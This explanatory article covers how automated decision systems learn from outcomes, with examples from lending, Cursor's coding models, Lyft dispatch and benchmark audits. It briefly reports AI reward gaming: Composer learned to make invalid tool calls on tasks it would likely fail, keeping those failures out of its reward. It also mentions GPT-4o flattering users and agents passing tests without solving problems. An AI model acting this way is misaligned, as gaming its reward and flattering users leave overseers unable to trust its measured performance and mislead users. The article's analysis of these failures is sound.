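# Outcome-based feedback loops in automated decision systems and the risk of unaccountable learning

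## What is an outcome-based feedback loop?

An outcome-based feedback loop is a cycle in which an automated system makes decisions, records how they turned out and changes its later decisions accordingly. A lender runs one when it retrains its scoring model on which borrowers repaid. Other examples are a software company retraining a coding assistant on its users' reactions and a registry ranking AI agents by how their past jobs went. The system's behaviour changes without anyone reviewing its past decisions and judging which were right.

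People learned from outcomes long before machine learning. The US Federal Reserve distinguishes "judgmental" lending, in which a loan officer decides, from credit scoring, in which a statistical model does, and notes that both rely on the assumption that past experience can predict future performance. A loan officer who has seen several restaurants default will examine the next restaurant's application more closely. In an automated loop, a computation uses past outcomes to change how every applicant is assessed at once, and a restaurant owner who is refused may have no loan officer to ask about the change.

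### Once round the loop

An imaginary lender makes one-year loans of $1,000. It earns $150 in interest when a borrower repays and loses $600, after recoveries, when a borrower defaults. If *p* is the probability that an applicant repays, the expected profit on a loan is 150*p* − 600(1 − *p*) dollars, which is positive when *p* is above 0.8. So the lender approves any applicant whose estimated chance of repaying is above 80%.

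The lender bases its estimates on its own records. Of the last 50 borrowers who had been self-employed for less than two years, 45 repaid, or 90%, so the lender approves the next 50 such applicants. A year later, 34 of them have repaid and 16 have not. The lender adds these results to its records, which now show 79 repayments in 100 loans. Its estimate drops to 79%, so it refuses the next newly self-employed applicant.

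The *outcome* is what people observe after a decision, here whether the borrower repaid. The *outcome measure* is the number the system computes from the outcome and tries to raise. This lender could score a repayment as 1 and a default as 0, or it could use profit in dollars. The two measures can rank the same loans differently. The *historic record* is the stored summary of past outcomes that later decisions draw on, here 79 out of 100. The *policy* is the rule that maps a situation to a decision, here "approve above 80%". In larger systems the policy is often a trained model, which may assign probabilities to several decisions instead of picking one.

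Nobody at this lender looked at any of the 16 defaults and asked whether approving that person had been a mistake. Doing so would be *human adjudication*, in which a person examines a single case and rules on whether the decision was right. That ruling can easily disagree with the outcome. If an applicant has a 90% chance of repaying, approving the loan is sound, but one in ten such loans still ends in default. A careless approval may also end with the borrower paying every instalment on time. A lender can learn from outcomes because this kind of luck mostly averages out over thousands of loans, though it does not average out for a single applicant.

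Real lenders go through the same steps, and the wait can be long. *Research into Scoring More Consumers, Part 2*, from FICO, the company behind a widely used American credit score, describes a 24-month window. The developers compute the predictive variables from a consumer's credit file at the start of the window and use the file at the end to classify the consumer as a good or bad payer. They drop consumers with no repayment history between the two dates from the sample. Upstart, an American company that supplies models to more than 100 banks and credit unions, uses each monthly payment as an outcome, so information about a loan starts to arrive long before the loan ends. At the end of 2025, it counted 104 million monthly repayment events in its training data, with about 117,000 new repayments falling due each business day.

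### What changes when the system learns

The imaginary lender changed only a stored score and kept its line at 80%. It could instead have kept its estimates and changed its choice rule by moving the line, say to 85% after a bad year. In systems with a trained model, the change usually happens in the model's weights, the many internal numbers that a training algorithm adjusts until the model's output does better, as measured by the recorded outcomes. The software company Cursor adjusts its coding model's weights in this way as often as every five hours, according to *Improving Composer through real-time RL* by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues.

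A historic record can consist of text as well as numbers. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) tested a memory system made by their own firm on an AI agent that handles simulated bank customers. The agent attempted each of 97 tasks four times. After every conversation, it learned whether it had succeeded and wrote a short rule of the form "when this happens, do that" into a shared store, which it could search in later conversations. The underlying model's weights never changed, and no person edited the store.

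Learning is easier to supervise when it changes a stored score or a written rule, which people can read, than when it changes a model's weights, which hardly anyone can read. But retraining the weights produces a distinct new version that somebody can test, and Tablan and colleagues list "a fresh evaluation and safety cycle for every update" among the reasons operators avoid it. A store that grows one note at a time avoids this cycle because there is never an obvious moment to test it. Their system has automatic filters that reject malicious or worthless notes, but these filters examine each note separately, while the agent's behaviour depends on all the notes it retrieves together.

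### Where feedback enters

The lender built its loop deliberately, by recording outcomes in its books and using the books to make decisions. Decisions also feed back to a lender through routes that nobody designed. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) sorts these routes by the part of the decision-making process that the decision affects. The process starts with a person from some population, who has a relevant characteristic that nobody can observe directly, such as creditworthiness. The lender measures features that stand in for creditworthiness, a model predicts repayment from those features, a threshold turns the prediction into a decision, and an outcome follows.

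In a *sampling* feedback loop, the decision changes who takes part, as when a group that has often been refused stops applying. In an *individual* loop, it changes the people themselves, as when a news recommender shifts its readers' opinions. In a *feature* loop, it changes only their measured characteristics, as when repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score and defaulting lowers it. In an *outcome* loop, it changes the result before anyone observes it, as when a lender charges a risky borrower more interest and the higher payments make default more likely. In an *ML (machine learning) model* loop, it changes the data available for retraining, since a lender can observe repayment only among people who received loans.

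The imaginary lender is now in the last of these situations. It has stopped lending to the newly self-employed, so it gets no further outcomes from them and cannot discover that its estimate is too low. This problem is known as selective labels.

A feedback loop, as Pagan and colleagues use the term, requires the decision to affect something. A weather service that retrains its model on measured rainfall would not have one, because its forecasts neither cause rain nor determine whether anyone measures it. They would call it an open-loop system with memory. It still learns from outcomes, but it is among the safest systems to leave learning on its own, because the forecast doesn't change the rainfall that gets recorded. Most of the trouble with outcome-based learning comes from systems whose decisions do change what gets recorded.

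Feedback can do harm, but it can also correct errors. Pagan and colleagues simulated a video platform with 1,000 users in two groups of nearly equal size, one of them less interested in a certain video. Users who did not get the recommendation left, and each newcomer was more likely to come from whichever group was then larger. After 10,000 steps, the less interested group had shrunk from 504 users to 89. In another run, the platform initially underestimated one group's interest, and feedback from new recommendations removed the error almost entirely. Both results follow from the researchers' assumptions, so neither indicates how common such effects are on real platforms, but they do show that a feedback loop does not always amplify bias. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a later review of the field, notes that some effects become observable only after a model has been in use for some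 time.

### Three jobs for people

Operators often respond to worries about automated decisions by promising a "human in the loop", a phrase that doesn't specify what the human does. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) point out that computer scientists use it both for an annotator who labels training examples and for a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) advise anyone who meets the phrase to ask whether it refers to learning or to decision-making. They stress that giving feedback to a learning system does not in itself mean overseeing it.

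People can do three different things in an outcome-based loop, one of which is to rule on single cases. Suppose a credit officer at the imaginary lender opens the file of a baker whom the system refused, and decides that the refusal was wrong. The baker gets her loan, but the system learns from the ruling only if it enters the historic record. Otherwise, the policy will refuse the next baker with the same figures.

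People can also approve new versions through a *release gate*, a check that each version must pass before use. For example, a retrained model may have to predict last year's defaults at least as well as the old one did. A committee may apply the check, or people may write tests for a computer to run. Either way, the check measures overall performance, so a version can pass while being wrong about bakers if it does well enough on everyone else.

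Somebody has to choose the measure. At the lender, a manager decided to judge loans by whether they were repaid within a year, even if the borrower had to sell her van to repay. People tend to make this choice once, early on, and then forget that it was a choice, though it affects every later decision.

Existing oversight schemes make similar distinctions under other names. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes people as in the loop when they approve each decision, on the loop when they monitor and step in on exceptions, and over the loop when they set objectives and review aggregate performance. Approving every decision turns into rubber-stamping as the volume grows, while reviewing aggregates catches harm to individuals late. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) separates real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting one patient's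 report, from systemic oversight, in which developers watch many cases and retrain or redesign the system. Baum and Laux add a causal test. A person is a gate if no decision can be issued without their contribution, and a switch if they can only interrupt. This kind of gate applies before each decision, unlike a release gate. Someone who reads the logs once a week or sets limits in advance shapes the process but never changes a decision that has already taken effect.

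A system may have no human adjudication of individual cases and still have people who oversee changes to its models and set its policy. Upstart reports that in the last quarter of 2025 more than 91% of its loans went through with no human involvement on its side. It also reports that its governance teams oversee model changes and that its partner banks keep control of their credit policy and risk appetite. It would be misleading to describe this arrangement as either "human in the loop" or "nobody in charge".

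### Why operators leave out the rulings

Outcomes are plentiful and take almost no extra work to collect, since borrowers repay or default anyway and the bank has to keep accounts. Expert rulings are scarce and slow to obtain. In *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark that compares AI output with professionals' work, experts needed over an hour on average to compare competing pieces of work, and two experts agreed only 71% of the time. Reviewing a loan file may well be faster, but if it took an hour and only one in fifty of the 117,000 daily repayments at Upstart needed a ruling, the reviews would fill the working day of nearly 300 people. The European Union's expert group on AI acknowledged in 2019, in definitions that *Human Agency and Oversight* repeats, that human intervention in every decision cycle is often neither possible nor desirable.

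*Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (2026) argues that an operator who relies on human experts to decide when and how to update a system is leaving "performance on the table indefinitely". This is an argument rather than a measurement, but the experiment with the simulated bank customers did measure gains from feedback. When the agent received only a one-bit verdict of success or failure after each conversation, its success rate rose to 1.6 times that of an agent without memory. When it also received the correct solution after each failure, which is harder to supply, the rate rose to 2.6 times. A failure verdict alone does not show what the right action would have been, so in those cases Tablan and colleagues allowed the agent to note only what to avoid.

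The easily collected signal in that experiment was also more reliable than most operators can expect. The benchmark compared the final state of the bank's database with a known answer, so its result was always correct. Operators who rely on customers to report whether a problem is solved may get wrong answers.

### Unaccountable learning

*Unaccountable learning* is a learned change in behaviour that nobody decided on, nobody can trace to its causes and nobody has a duty to answer for. Learning without adjudication can still be accountable. At the imaginary lender, nobody decided to turn away the newly self-employed or ruled on any of their cases. But anyone with access to the books can quickly see that the lender refused them because only 79 of 100 loans were repaid, below its 80% cutoff. If the law also obliges the lender to justify its refusals, somebody has to answer for them.

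Even in this example, changes quickly become harder to trace. The lender expected about 45 repayments from its second group of 50 and got 34, a gap too large to attribute to chance. The lender can't tell from its books whether the newly self-employed had become worse risks or a recession had hit every borrower that year, and the two explanations call for different responses. (Upstart maintains an index of economic conditions to help its lenders with this problem.) If the lender replaced its single ratio with a model that uses thousands of variables and learns from the repayments of a hundred lenders, small shifts in many weights would produce the same refusals. If the lender then referred complaints to the vendor, and the vendor replied that the model merely reflects the data, all three parts of the definition might well apply.

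*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) contrasts algorithmic systems with human decision-makers, whom others can question or hold accountable. The contrast holds for the model itself, but one can still question whoever chose the measure, set the 80% threshold or approved the new version, if the operator has recorded who they were. Having a person sign off on each decision doesn't guarantee accountability either. Wilson and colleagues cite Ben Green's argument that human oversight policies can let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and then shirk accountability for the harm.

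## How does a system turn outcomes into new behaviour?

A system turns outcomes into new behaviour through an *update rule*, a formula that combines the current record or policy with the latest reward to produce a new version. The reward is the outcome measure expressed as one number per decision, as in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by using the scores its actions receive, without being given the correct answer.

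### Keeping an average

The imaginary lender used a running average. If *Q* is its current estimate, *r* the newest reward (1 for a repayment, 0 for a default) and *n* the number of outcomes including the new one, the rule is

*Q* ← *Q* + (*r* − *Q*)/*n*

The term in brackets is the prediction error, the gap between what happened and what the lender expected. With 79 repayments in 100 loans, *Q* is 0.79. One more repayment raises it by 0.21/101, or about 0.002, and one more default lowers it by 0.79/101, or about 0.008. After thousands of loans, a single outcome barely changes *Q*. That is fine while borrowers stay the same, but it makes the lender slow to respond to a recession.

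An operator can make the estimate react faster by replacing 1/*n* with a fixed step such as 0.1. The latest 22 loans then carry about 90% of the weight. The estimate reflects real changes sooner, but it also reacts more to chance. A single default would lower it from 0.81 to 0.73, below the lender's 80% cutoff, and the lender would start refusing a whole group of applicants.

An average is only an estimate, and the system still needs a way to choose between actions. The simplest way is to take the action with the highest estimate, which computer scientists call a greedy policy. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) shows how this policy can get stuck. Suppose three actions succeed 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, and the system starts by assuming 50% for each. If it tries the worst action twice and succeeds both times, its estimate for that action rises to 75%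 while the others stay at 50%, so it picks the worst action again. As results accumulate, the estimate settles at 70%, which is correct and still higher than 50%, so the system may never try the action that works 90% of the time. Its recorded outcomes are all accurate, but its estimates for the two untried actions remain wrong.

### Trying what looks second best

The remedy is exploration, or sometimes making a decision that does not look best in order to see its outcome. Bandit algorithms balance exploration against choosing the option that has worked best so far. They are named after the "one-armed bandit", an old name for a slot machine. One of the oldest, Thompson sampling, was proposed in 1933 for dividing patients between two treatments in a clinical trial.

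The system keeps two counts for each action, *α* for successes and *β* for failures, which can both start at 1. After taking an action and seeing a reward *r* of 1 or 0, it updates that action's counts:

(*α*, *β*) ← (*α* + *r*, *β* + 1 − *r*)

The two counts define a Beta distribution, a curve showing how plausible each success rate is given the results so far. Its mean is *α*/(*α* + *β*), and it narrows as the counts grow. For each decision, the system draws one random success rate from each action's curve and takes the action with the highest draw.

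Russo and colleagues give an example of three actions with success and failure counts of (600, 400), (400, 600) and (4, 6). Their mean success rates are 60%, 40% and 40%, so a greedy policy would always take the first action. Thompson sampling takes the first action 82% of the time and the third 18% of the time. It almost never takes the second, because a thousand results show that it is very unlikely to be the best, while the third has only ten results. One more success would raise the third action's mean from 40% to 45%, and one more failure would lower it to 36%. A cruder method that explores at random would waste half its experiments on the second action.

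At the imaginary lender, 79 repayments and 21 defaults give the newly self-employed counts of (80, 22). A draw from that curve exceeds the lender's 80% cutoff about 36% of the time. If the lender approved applicants whenever the draw exceeded the cutoff, it would accept more than a third of this group instead of none, and it would find out whether the bad year was a fluke. If the true repayment rate is 79%, each of these loans loses $7.50 on average, a modest price for the information. However, two bakers with identical files could get different answers on the same morning, and the lender could truthfully explain the difference only by saying that the draws were random. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that systems dealing with people have less room to explore anyway, because a bad experiment can harm someone, burden them or drive them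 away.

### Making rewarded actions more likely

Averages and counts work when there is a short list of actions. A coding assistant can write an enormous number of different suggestions and may never write the same one twice, so a separate record for each would be useless. *Policy gradient* methods do without such records and adjust the policy directly. The policy has weights *θ* and gives each possible action *a* in situation *s* a probability π(*a* | *s*). After an action earns reward *R*, the update is

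*θ* ← *θ* + *η* · *R* · ∇log π(*a* | *s*)

The last term is the direction of weight change that makes the action just taken more likely, and *η* is a small step size. A positive reward moves the weights in that direction, a negative reward moves them the opposite way, and a reward of zero leaves them unchanged.

Cursor uses this method for Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and displays it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. In September 2025 Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explained the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If *p* is the chance that the programmer accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

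0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

Showing no suggestion scores 0, so showing one is better on average only when *p* is above 25%. The same calculation gives the lender's 80% cutoff, since a gain of $150 and a loss of $600 make 600/(150 + 600) = 0.8. In both cases, somebody set the cutoff by choosing the values of the gain and the loss. The 25% cutoff reflects a judgement that programmers will put up with three rejected suggestions for each one they accept.

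A toy model with a single weight, *θ*, for each kind of situation shows how training arrives at this rule. The probability of showing a suggestion is 1/(1 + e^−*θ*), and *η* is 1. At *θ* = 0, the model shows a suggestion half the time. An accepted suggestion then adds 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375 to *θ*, a rejected one subtracts 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125, and showing none leaves *θ* unchanged. In situations where programmers accept four of ten suggestions, *θ* changes by a total of 4 × 0.375 − 6 × 0.125 = 0.75, and the probability of showing one rises to 68%. Where they accept one in ten, *θ* changes by 0.375 − 9 × 0.125 = −0.75, and the probability falls to 32%. After many rounds, the model nearly always makes suggestions in the first kind of situation and hardly ever in the second.

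This procedure never calculates *p*. Jackson and colleagues presume that the real model forms some internal estimate of it, but they leave that to the optimiser. They contrast this with GitHub Copilot, a rival assistant. In 2022 Parth Thakkar found that Copilot used a small separate model with 11 inputs, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and withheld any suggestion that scored below 15%. An engineer can look up that 15% and change it, whereas Tab's cutoff exists only as an effect of its weights, so changing it means changing the reward and retraining. In return, Cursor gets a filter that draws on what the large model has learned about code.

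The actual reward also accounts for a suggestion's size and the chance to jump elsewhere in the code and suggest more. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and the new model makes 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher accept rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before. Nearly all of the improvement came from withholding suggestions they would have rejected. Fewer interruptions are a real benefit, but the accept rate is close to what the training rewarded, so the figures are good evidence that the loop works as designed and weaker evidence that anyone's code improved.

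### Why old data goes stale

The policy gradient formula is right on average only if the actions come from the policy being updated. After an update, the stored reactions belong to the previous version. They cover suggestions the new version would no longer make and miss ones it has started making. So Cursor releases the new version, collects reactions to it and trains again, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours a round. Programmers' habits don't change that fast. *Position* notes that the tight schedule comes from the learning method Cursor chose, not from the environment. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning* contrasts policy gradient methods with others that keep old experience in a buffer and reuse it.

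Operators can also correct for stale data, which was logged under an older policy. The system logs the probability of each action it takes, and training weights each outcome by the new policy's probability of that action divided by the old policy's. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this as part of running such a system in production. The correction works badly when the two policies differ a lot. If the old policy took an action 1% of the time and the new one takes it 50% of the time, each logged instance counts fifty times, and a few lucky results can dominate the update. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning from Delayed Marketplace Feedback for Objective-Weight Adaptation* (2026) describes how the delivery company DoorDash trained a dispatch policy entirely from logs, with an adjustable penalty to keep the learner conservative, before trying it on live orders.

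Cursor's method uses fresh data on how users react to each new version. The only way to get that data is to give users the new version, so every version is also an experiment on them, which complicates oversight.

### Five hours at Cursor

In March 2026 Jackson and colleagues described the same approach for Composer, Cursor's agent for whole programming tasks. Software in the editor turns users' behaviour into signals, and data pipelines condense billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from these sessions into rewards. A training program then calculates how to adjust all the model's weights. Cursor runs the new version through a set of tests. One of these, CursorBench, consists of tasks from the company's own engineers' coding sessions, according to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). If Cursor finds no significant regression, it deploys the new version. The whole cycle takes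 about five hours.

Engineers wrote the reward, chose the tests and monitor overall behaviour. They changed the reward once, when monitoring showed that Composer was making fewer and fewer edits. Users supply the reactions, but a programmer who deletes an edit is doing her own work and hasn't been asked to judge whether the agent was right to make it. The software converts these reactions into rewards and the rewards into new weights, and no step requires a person to examine a single edit or decide what a given update should teach. Automated tests determine whether the new version can be released. Jackson and colleagues do not say whether a person also approves the result, and approval might not mean much when several releases are possible in a day.

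Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which randomly splits users between two versions and compares the results. The agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the delay before responses fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error. The first two improvements are small, but that may be enough for a company that can release a new version every five hours.

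Other companies have since involved people at different points in the loop. On November 17, 2026, *Microsoft rolls out new first-party models* (Dotson, 2026) reported that customers of Microsoft's Foundry platform can apply reinforcement learning with their own organisation's data. A preview feature lets experts rate and comment on what an agent did, and their ratings feed the improvement loop, so some human judgments of individual cases reach the learning system. Google's *Introducing Stitch Loop* describes an agent that proposes changes to a software product, monitors live data and learns from the results. A person must review all code before the agent can merge it, but this review doesn't cover what the agent later learns from the results, which will influence what it proposes next.

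### What a driver in Oakland is worth

Lyft, an American ride-hailing company, has run a faster loop than Cursor's since 2021, without a language model. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally et al., 2023) describes how it matches drivers to riders. The closest driver is often the wrong choice, because each trip moves a driver to a new place, where there may be plenty of riders or none. Lyft's system therefore estimates a value *V*(*s*) for every place and time, which is the amount an available driver there can expect to earn over the following hours. If one driver starts in Oakland at 7 am and earns $300, and another earns $150, the value of being in Oakland at 7 am is their average, $225.

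Waiting for drivers to finish their shifts would make learning slow, so the system updates the value after every trip:

*V*(*s*) ← *V*(*s*) + *α*(*r* + *γ*ᵈ*V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*))

This is the running average again, with a fixed step *α*. The target is now the fare *r* plus the estimated value of the destination *s*′, because nobody knows the final earnings yet. The factor *γ*ᵈ slightly discounts later earnings according to the trip's duration *d*. Suppose the Oakland driver takes a $45 ride to San Francisco, where the value on arrival is $200. Ignoring the discount, the target for Oakland is $245, $20 more than the current estimate. With a step of 0.1, the estimate rises to $227. When a driver sits idle, the estimate gradually falls.

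Every few seconds, the system scores each possible pair of waiting rider and available driver by adding the fare to the change in the driver's prospects, allowing for the chance of a cancellation. The San Francisco trip scores 45 + 200 − 225 = $20. A $60 ride to a suburb where the value is only $140 would score −$25, despite the higher fare. A conventional optimisation method then picks the set of pairs with the highest total. Learning affects only the scores. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* finds that production systems generally work this way, with the learner confined to a narrow component of an otherwise ordinary controller.

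Lyft's engineers estimated the values with a weighted sum of simpler factors, such as map squares, times of day and vehicle types, rather than a neural network, because they judged deep learning not transparent enough for such a critical component. People can therefore inspect what the system has learned. On a map of San Francisco, high values appear only downtown at night but cover a much wider area on a weekday morning. In Miami, the values rose above the previous week's on New Year's Eve and came back down a few days later. Nobody approves each of the hundreds of millions of matches made every year, but an engineer who saw implausible values on the map would at least know where to start investigating.

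A normal A/B test of the system would have been worthless, because using the new algorithm for half of Lyft's riders would also have improved the spread of drivers around the city for the other half. Lyft instead ran a *switchback* test, turning the algorithm on and off for everyone in a region. In the simplified version that Azagirre and colleagues describe, a random draw decides whether the algorithm is on in a given hour, the next hour gets the opposite setting, and the following week reverses both. They discard the data around each switch. In practice, most measures took two or three hours to settle after a switch, so the periods had to be longer than four hours, and the test ran for a month. DoorDash used two-hour periods over two weeks in its switchback test and checked for effects that carried over from one period to the next.

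When Lyft used its new algorithm, the share of requests for which it could find no driver fell by 13%, rider cancellations fell by 3% and five-star ratings rose by 1%. Lyft estimated from internal models that the extra revenue was more than $30 million a year. The algorithm maximises drivers' expected earnings, and Azagirre and colleagues say that drivers gained earning opportunities, but their four reported results don't include drivers' actual earnings. *Position* credits the gains to the system's ability to keep adapting. The test can't establish that, because it compared the new algorithm with an older one that did not look ahead. A version that looked ahead using fixed values might have achieved much of the same gain.

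### Slow and noisy outcomes

Lyft learns the fare at once, and Composer usually gets a reaction within an hour. A car maker has to wait much longer to find out whether someone buys a car. *SalesLoop* (Zhang, July 2026) describes a system at a Chinese maker of electric and hybrid cars that ranks potential customers for sales staff to call. The system waits 30 days for the outcomes, retrains and starts again. It completed about five updates in a 160-day trial, a period in which Tab could have completed about 2,000.

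Sales are also rare, with only about 1.5% of the people on the list committing to buy. Among 10,000 people, a 5% improvement would add seven or eight buyers to the expected 150, but chance alone typically shifts that count by about 12 in either direction. The trial covered 16.5 million potential customers and 280 sales specialists in two provinces, and found 4.7% and 8.7% more purchase commitments than without the system. Even at that scale, the smaller gain was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.047).

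With so few successes to learn from, Zhang tries to get more information out of each one. The reward for a buyer is

*R* = 1/log₂(rank + 1) × (1 − days/30)

where the rank is the buyer's position on the old model's list. Someone ranked first who commits on day 3 earns the model 0.9, and someone ranked 1,000th who commits on the same day earns it about 0.09. Anyone who doesn't buy counts as zero. So does a buyer who commits on day 30, even though the company has sold a car. The rank factor is odder still. A buyer in 1,000th place is exactly the kind of customer the old model underrated, but training sets her target well below that of an equally quick buyer whom the model had already put first. She still moves ahead of people who never bought, so the model does learn from her, only less than it might.

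Delay also means that conditions may have changed by the time a system learns from an outcome. Chinese New Year promotions can shift the number of potential customers by 40–60% and bring in more casual browsers, so a model trained on holiday outcomes is then used on a different mix of customers in an ordinary month. A faster loop reduces this problem but does not remove noise. Jackson and colleagues found that, even with fresh data, Composer's signal was noisy enough to need large batches before progress showed. They expect feedback to become slower as agents take on longer jobs, but also clearer, because users will be judging a finished piece of work.

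### Which decision gets the credit

Outcomes are also harder to learn from when a job takes many steps. A lender makes one decision and sees one outcome, but a programming agent may take hundreds of steps before anyone finds out whether the result works. Deciding how much each step contributed is the *credit assignment* problem. Lyft's value estimates are one solution, since they give a trip credit for taking the driver somewhere good before the next passenger gets in. This works because a few facts, such as place and time, are enough to describe a driver's situation, whereas no one has a similarly simple way to describe half-finished software.

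Training for coding agents usually assigns credit less precisely. When Cursor trains Composer 2 in simulated sessions, the agent attempts each task several times, and the final reward applies to every token in an attempt. Suppose two of four attempts succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Subtracting the average reward of 0.5 gives every token in the successful attempts +0.5 and every token in the failed ones −0.5. A foolish step in a successful attempt therefore becomes more likely, as do the good steps around it. Over many tasks, the foolish step should appear more often in failures and become less likely, but only if it does enough damage to affect the result.

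Systems often fail to turn outcomes into new behaviour. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* gives the example of an agent that calls a tool it doesn't have, gets an error message and carries on. One error among hundreds of calls barely changes the final reward, so training does little to discourage it. Training software can make this worse. According to *Arctic-SWE*, published by the data company Snowflake in October 2026, such software often gives an agent a hint to get it past a malformed step, and if the attempt then succeeds, the malformed step shares the reward. When Snowflake's researchers ran 13 deliberately malformed tool calls through four public training frameworks, most of the calls still ran. Snowflake's own system ends an attempt at the first invalid step and gives it a reward of zero.

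Cursor addresses this by inserting a short hint at the point where the agent went wrong, such as a list of the tools it does have. The hint changes what the model would do next, and training then moves the model towards that improved behaviour without the hint, for that step only. OpenClaw-RL, a research framework from Princeton, uses a second model to judge each action. According to The Decoder's *OpenClaw-RL trains AI agents "simply by talking"*, this second model reads what followed the action, such as a user repeating a question, and classifies the action as good, bad or neutral, while training updates the weights in parallel with live use. Both methods give the learner more precise feedback than a final score can, because they add judgements about single steps to the outcome. This brings something like adjudication back into the loop, with software doing much or all of the judging.

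## What do these systems count as an outcome?

What a system learns depends on which outcome its operator chooses to reward, such as a repaid loan or a press of the Tab key, even though the update rule works the same way for either. Most operators choose from what they can already collect, and their outcome measures fall into four kinds. *Events in the world* include a loan repaid or a patient readmitted to hospital. *Reactions* are people's responses to the system's work, such as giving it a thumbs-up or keeping an edit it made. *Automatic checks* run tests on the output or compare it with a known answer. *Business figures*, such as revenue or the number of daily users, measure how the operator is doing.

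| Kind of measure | Delay | Coverage | Noise | Who can influence it | Distance from the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events in the world | Days to years | Only cases in which the decision let the event happen | Luck in each single case | The people concerned, the economy, the decision itself | Often short, but the event hides how it came about |
| Reactions | Seconds to days | Only people who respond, unless silence counts too | High, from habit, mood and distraction | Users, and the system through how it presents its work | Short for what users notice, long for what they don't |
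| Automatic checks | Seconds to hours | Every case that has a test or a known answer | Low, but a faulty test repeats its error | Whoever writes the tests, and a system that finds gaps in them | As long as the list of things nobody tested |
| Business figures | A day to a year | All customers, but rarely traceable to one decision | High, from seasons, prices and competitors | Managers, rivals and customers | Long, unless the operator's interest is the goal |

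The kinds overlap at the edges, since a repayment is an event for the borrower and income for the lender.

### Events and reactions

People rarely dispute whether an event happened, but they can disagree about what it means. A patient may return to hospital because the surgeon made a mistake or because nobody at home could change a dressing, and either case counts as a readmission. The operator also has to decide how long to track outcomes. If a lender looks only at the first 12 months of a loan, a borrower who first misses a payment in month 13 counts as a success.

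User reactions arrive much sooner, but most users never rate anything, so operators watch what users do and have to decide what doing nothing means. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an experiment with a code-completion plugin that recorded an acceptance when the programmer pressed Tab. It recorded a rejection if the programmer did not press Tab within 10 seconds or edited something else. Training would therefore treat a suggestion as rejected even if the programmer had only looked away to answer the phone.

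Cursor measures whether Composer's edits survive and whether users send dissatisfied follow-ups. These measures cover a longer period but still depend on someone checking the work. A bad edit can survive because nobody has read it, and a dissatisfied user may give up without sending a message. Training on user reactions also rewards whatever people like to hear, which is how a 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o came to flatter its users.

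A learning system can influence which of its outcomes get counted. Jackson and colleagues originally discarded any example in which Composer made an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which kept those failures out of its reward. This continued until the engineers began counting invalid calls as negative examples.

### When the tests pass

Automatic checks don't depend on users giving feedback. An operator can test every attempt by a coding agent and have the results within minutes. The weakness of these checks is that an attempt can pass the tests without doing the job.

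The research organisation METR measured this gap on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects, where an agent's fix counts as a success if it passes the tests. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 AI-written fixes without knowing who or what had written them. They would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for the maintainers' inconsistency. Some of the rejected code was merely untidy, but some broke other parts of the program or failed to solve the reported problem.

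The adjustment matters because the maintainers were not very consistent. METR also gave them 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted, and they approved only 68% of these. METR therefore treated 68% as a full score, so a model with 34% of its fixes approved would get 50%. On this scale, the models' test scores were about 24 percentage points higher than their scores from the maintainers. The newest model in the study dates from late 2025, and the agents had one attempt each and could not respond to comments, so today's gap may well be smaller.

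Tests can also be wrong in the other direction. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of coding tasks, 731 of them public. Using AI agents and experienced engineers, the company estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some tests required details that weren't in the instructions, so they rejected correct code. Others checked so little of the requested feature that an incomplete fix could pass. The best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only about 70% of the tasks were sound, the models must have been passing some of the broken ones.

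Both studies concern benchmarks, but coding agents often train on similar tests, where these errors do more damage. The errors don't average out as a borrower's luck does, because a faulty test gives the same wrong result every time. Running it more often reinforces the wrong behavior.

### The GPT-5 router

In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT, a system that learned from both users' reactions and some measure of correctness. It consisted of several models. A fast one answered most questions, and a slower *reasoning* model, which works through a problem before replying, answered the harder ones. A *router* chose between them based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the tools it needed and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI said it trained the router continuously on "real signals", including when users switched models, how often they preferred particular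 responses, and measured correctness.

The first two signals are reactions. The third sounds like an automatic check, though OpenAI does not explain in its description how it measured correctness. The company also has not published how much each signal counted, so nobody outside it can tell whether a quick wrong answer that pleased the user counted for or against the router's choice.

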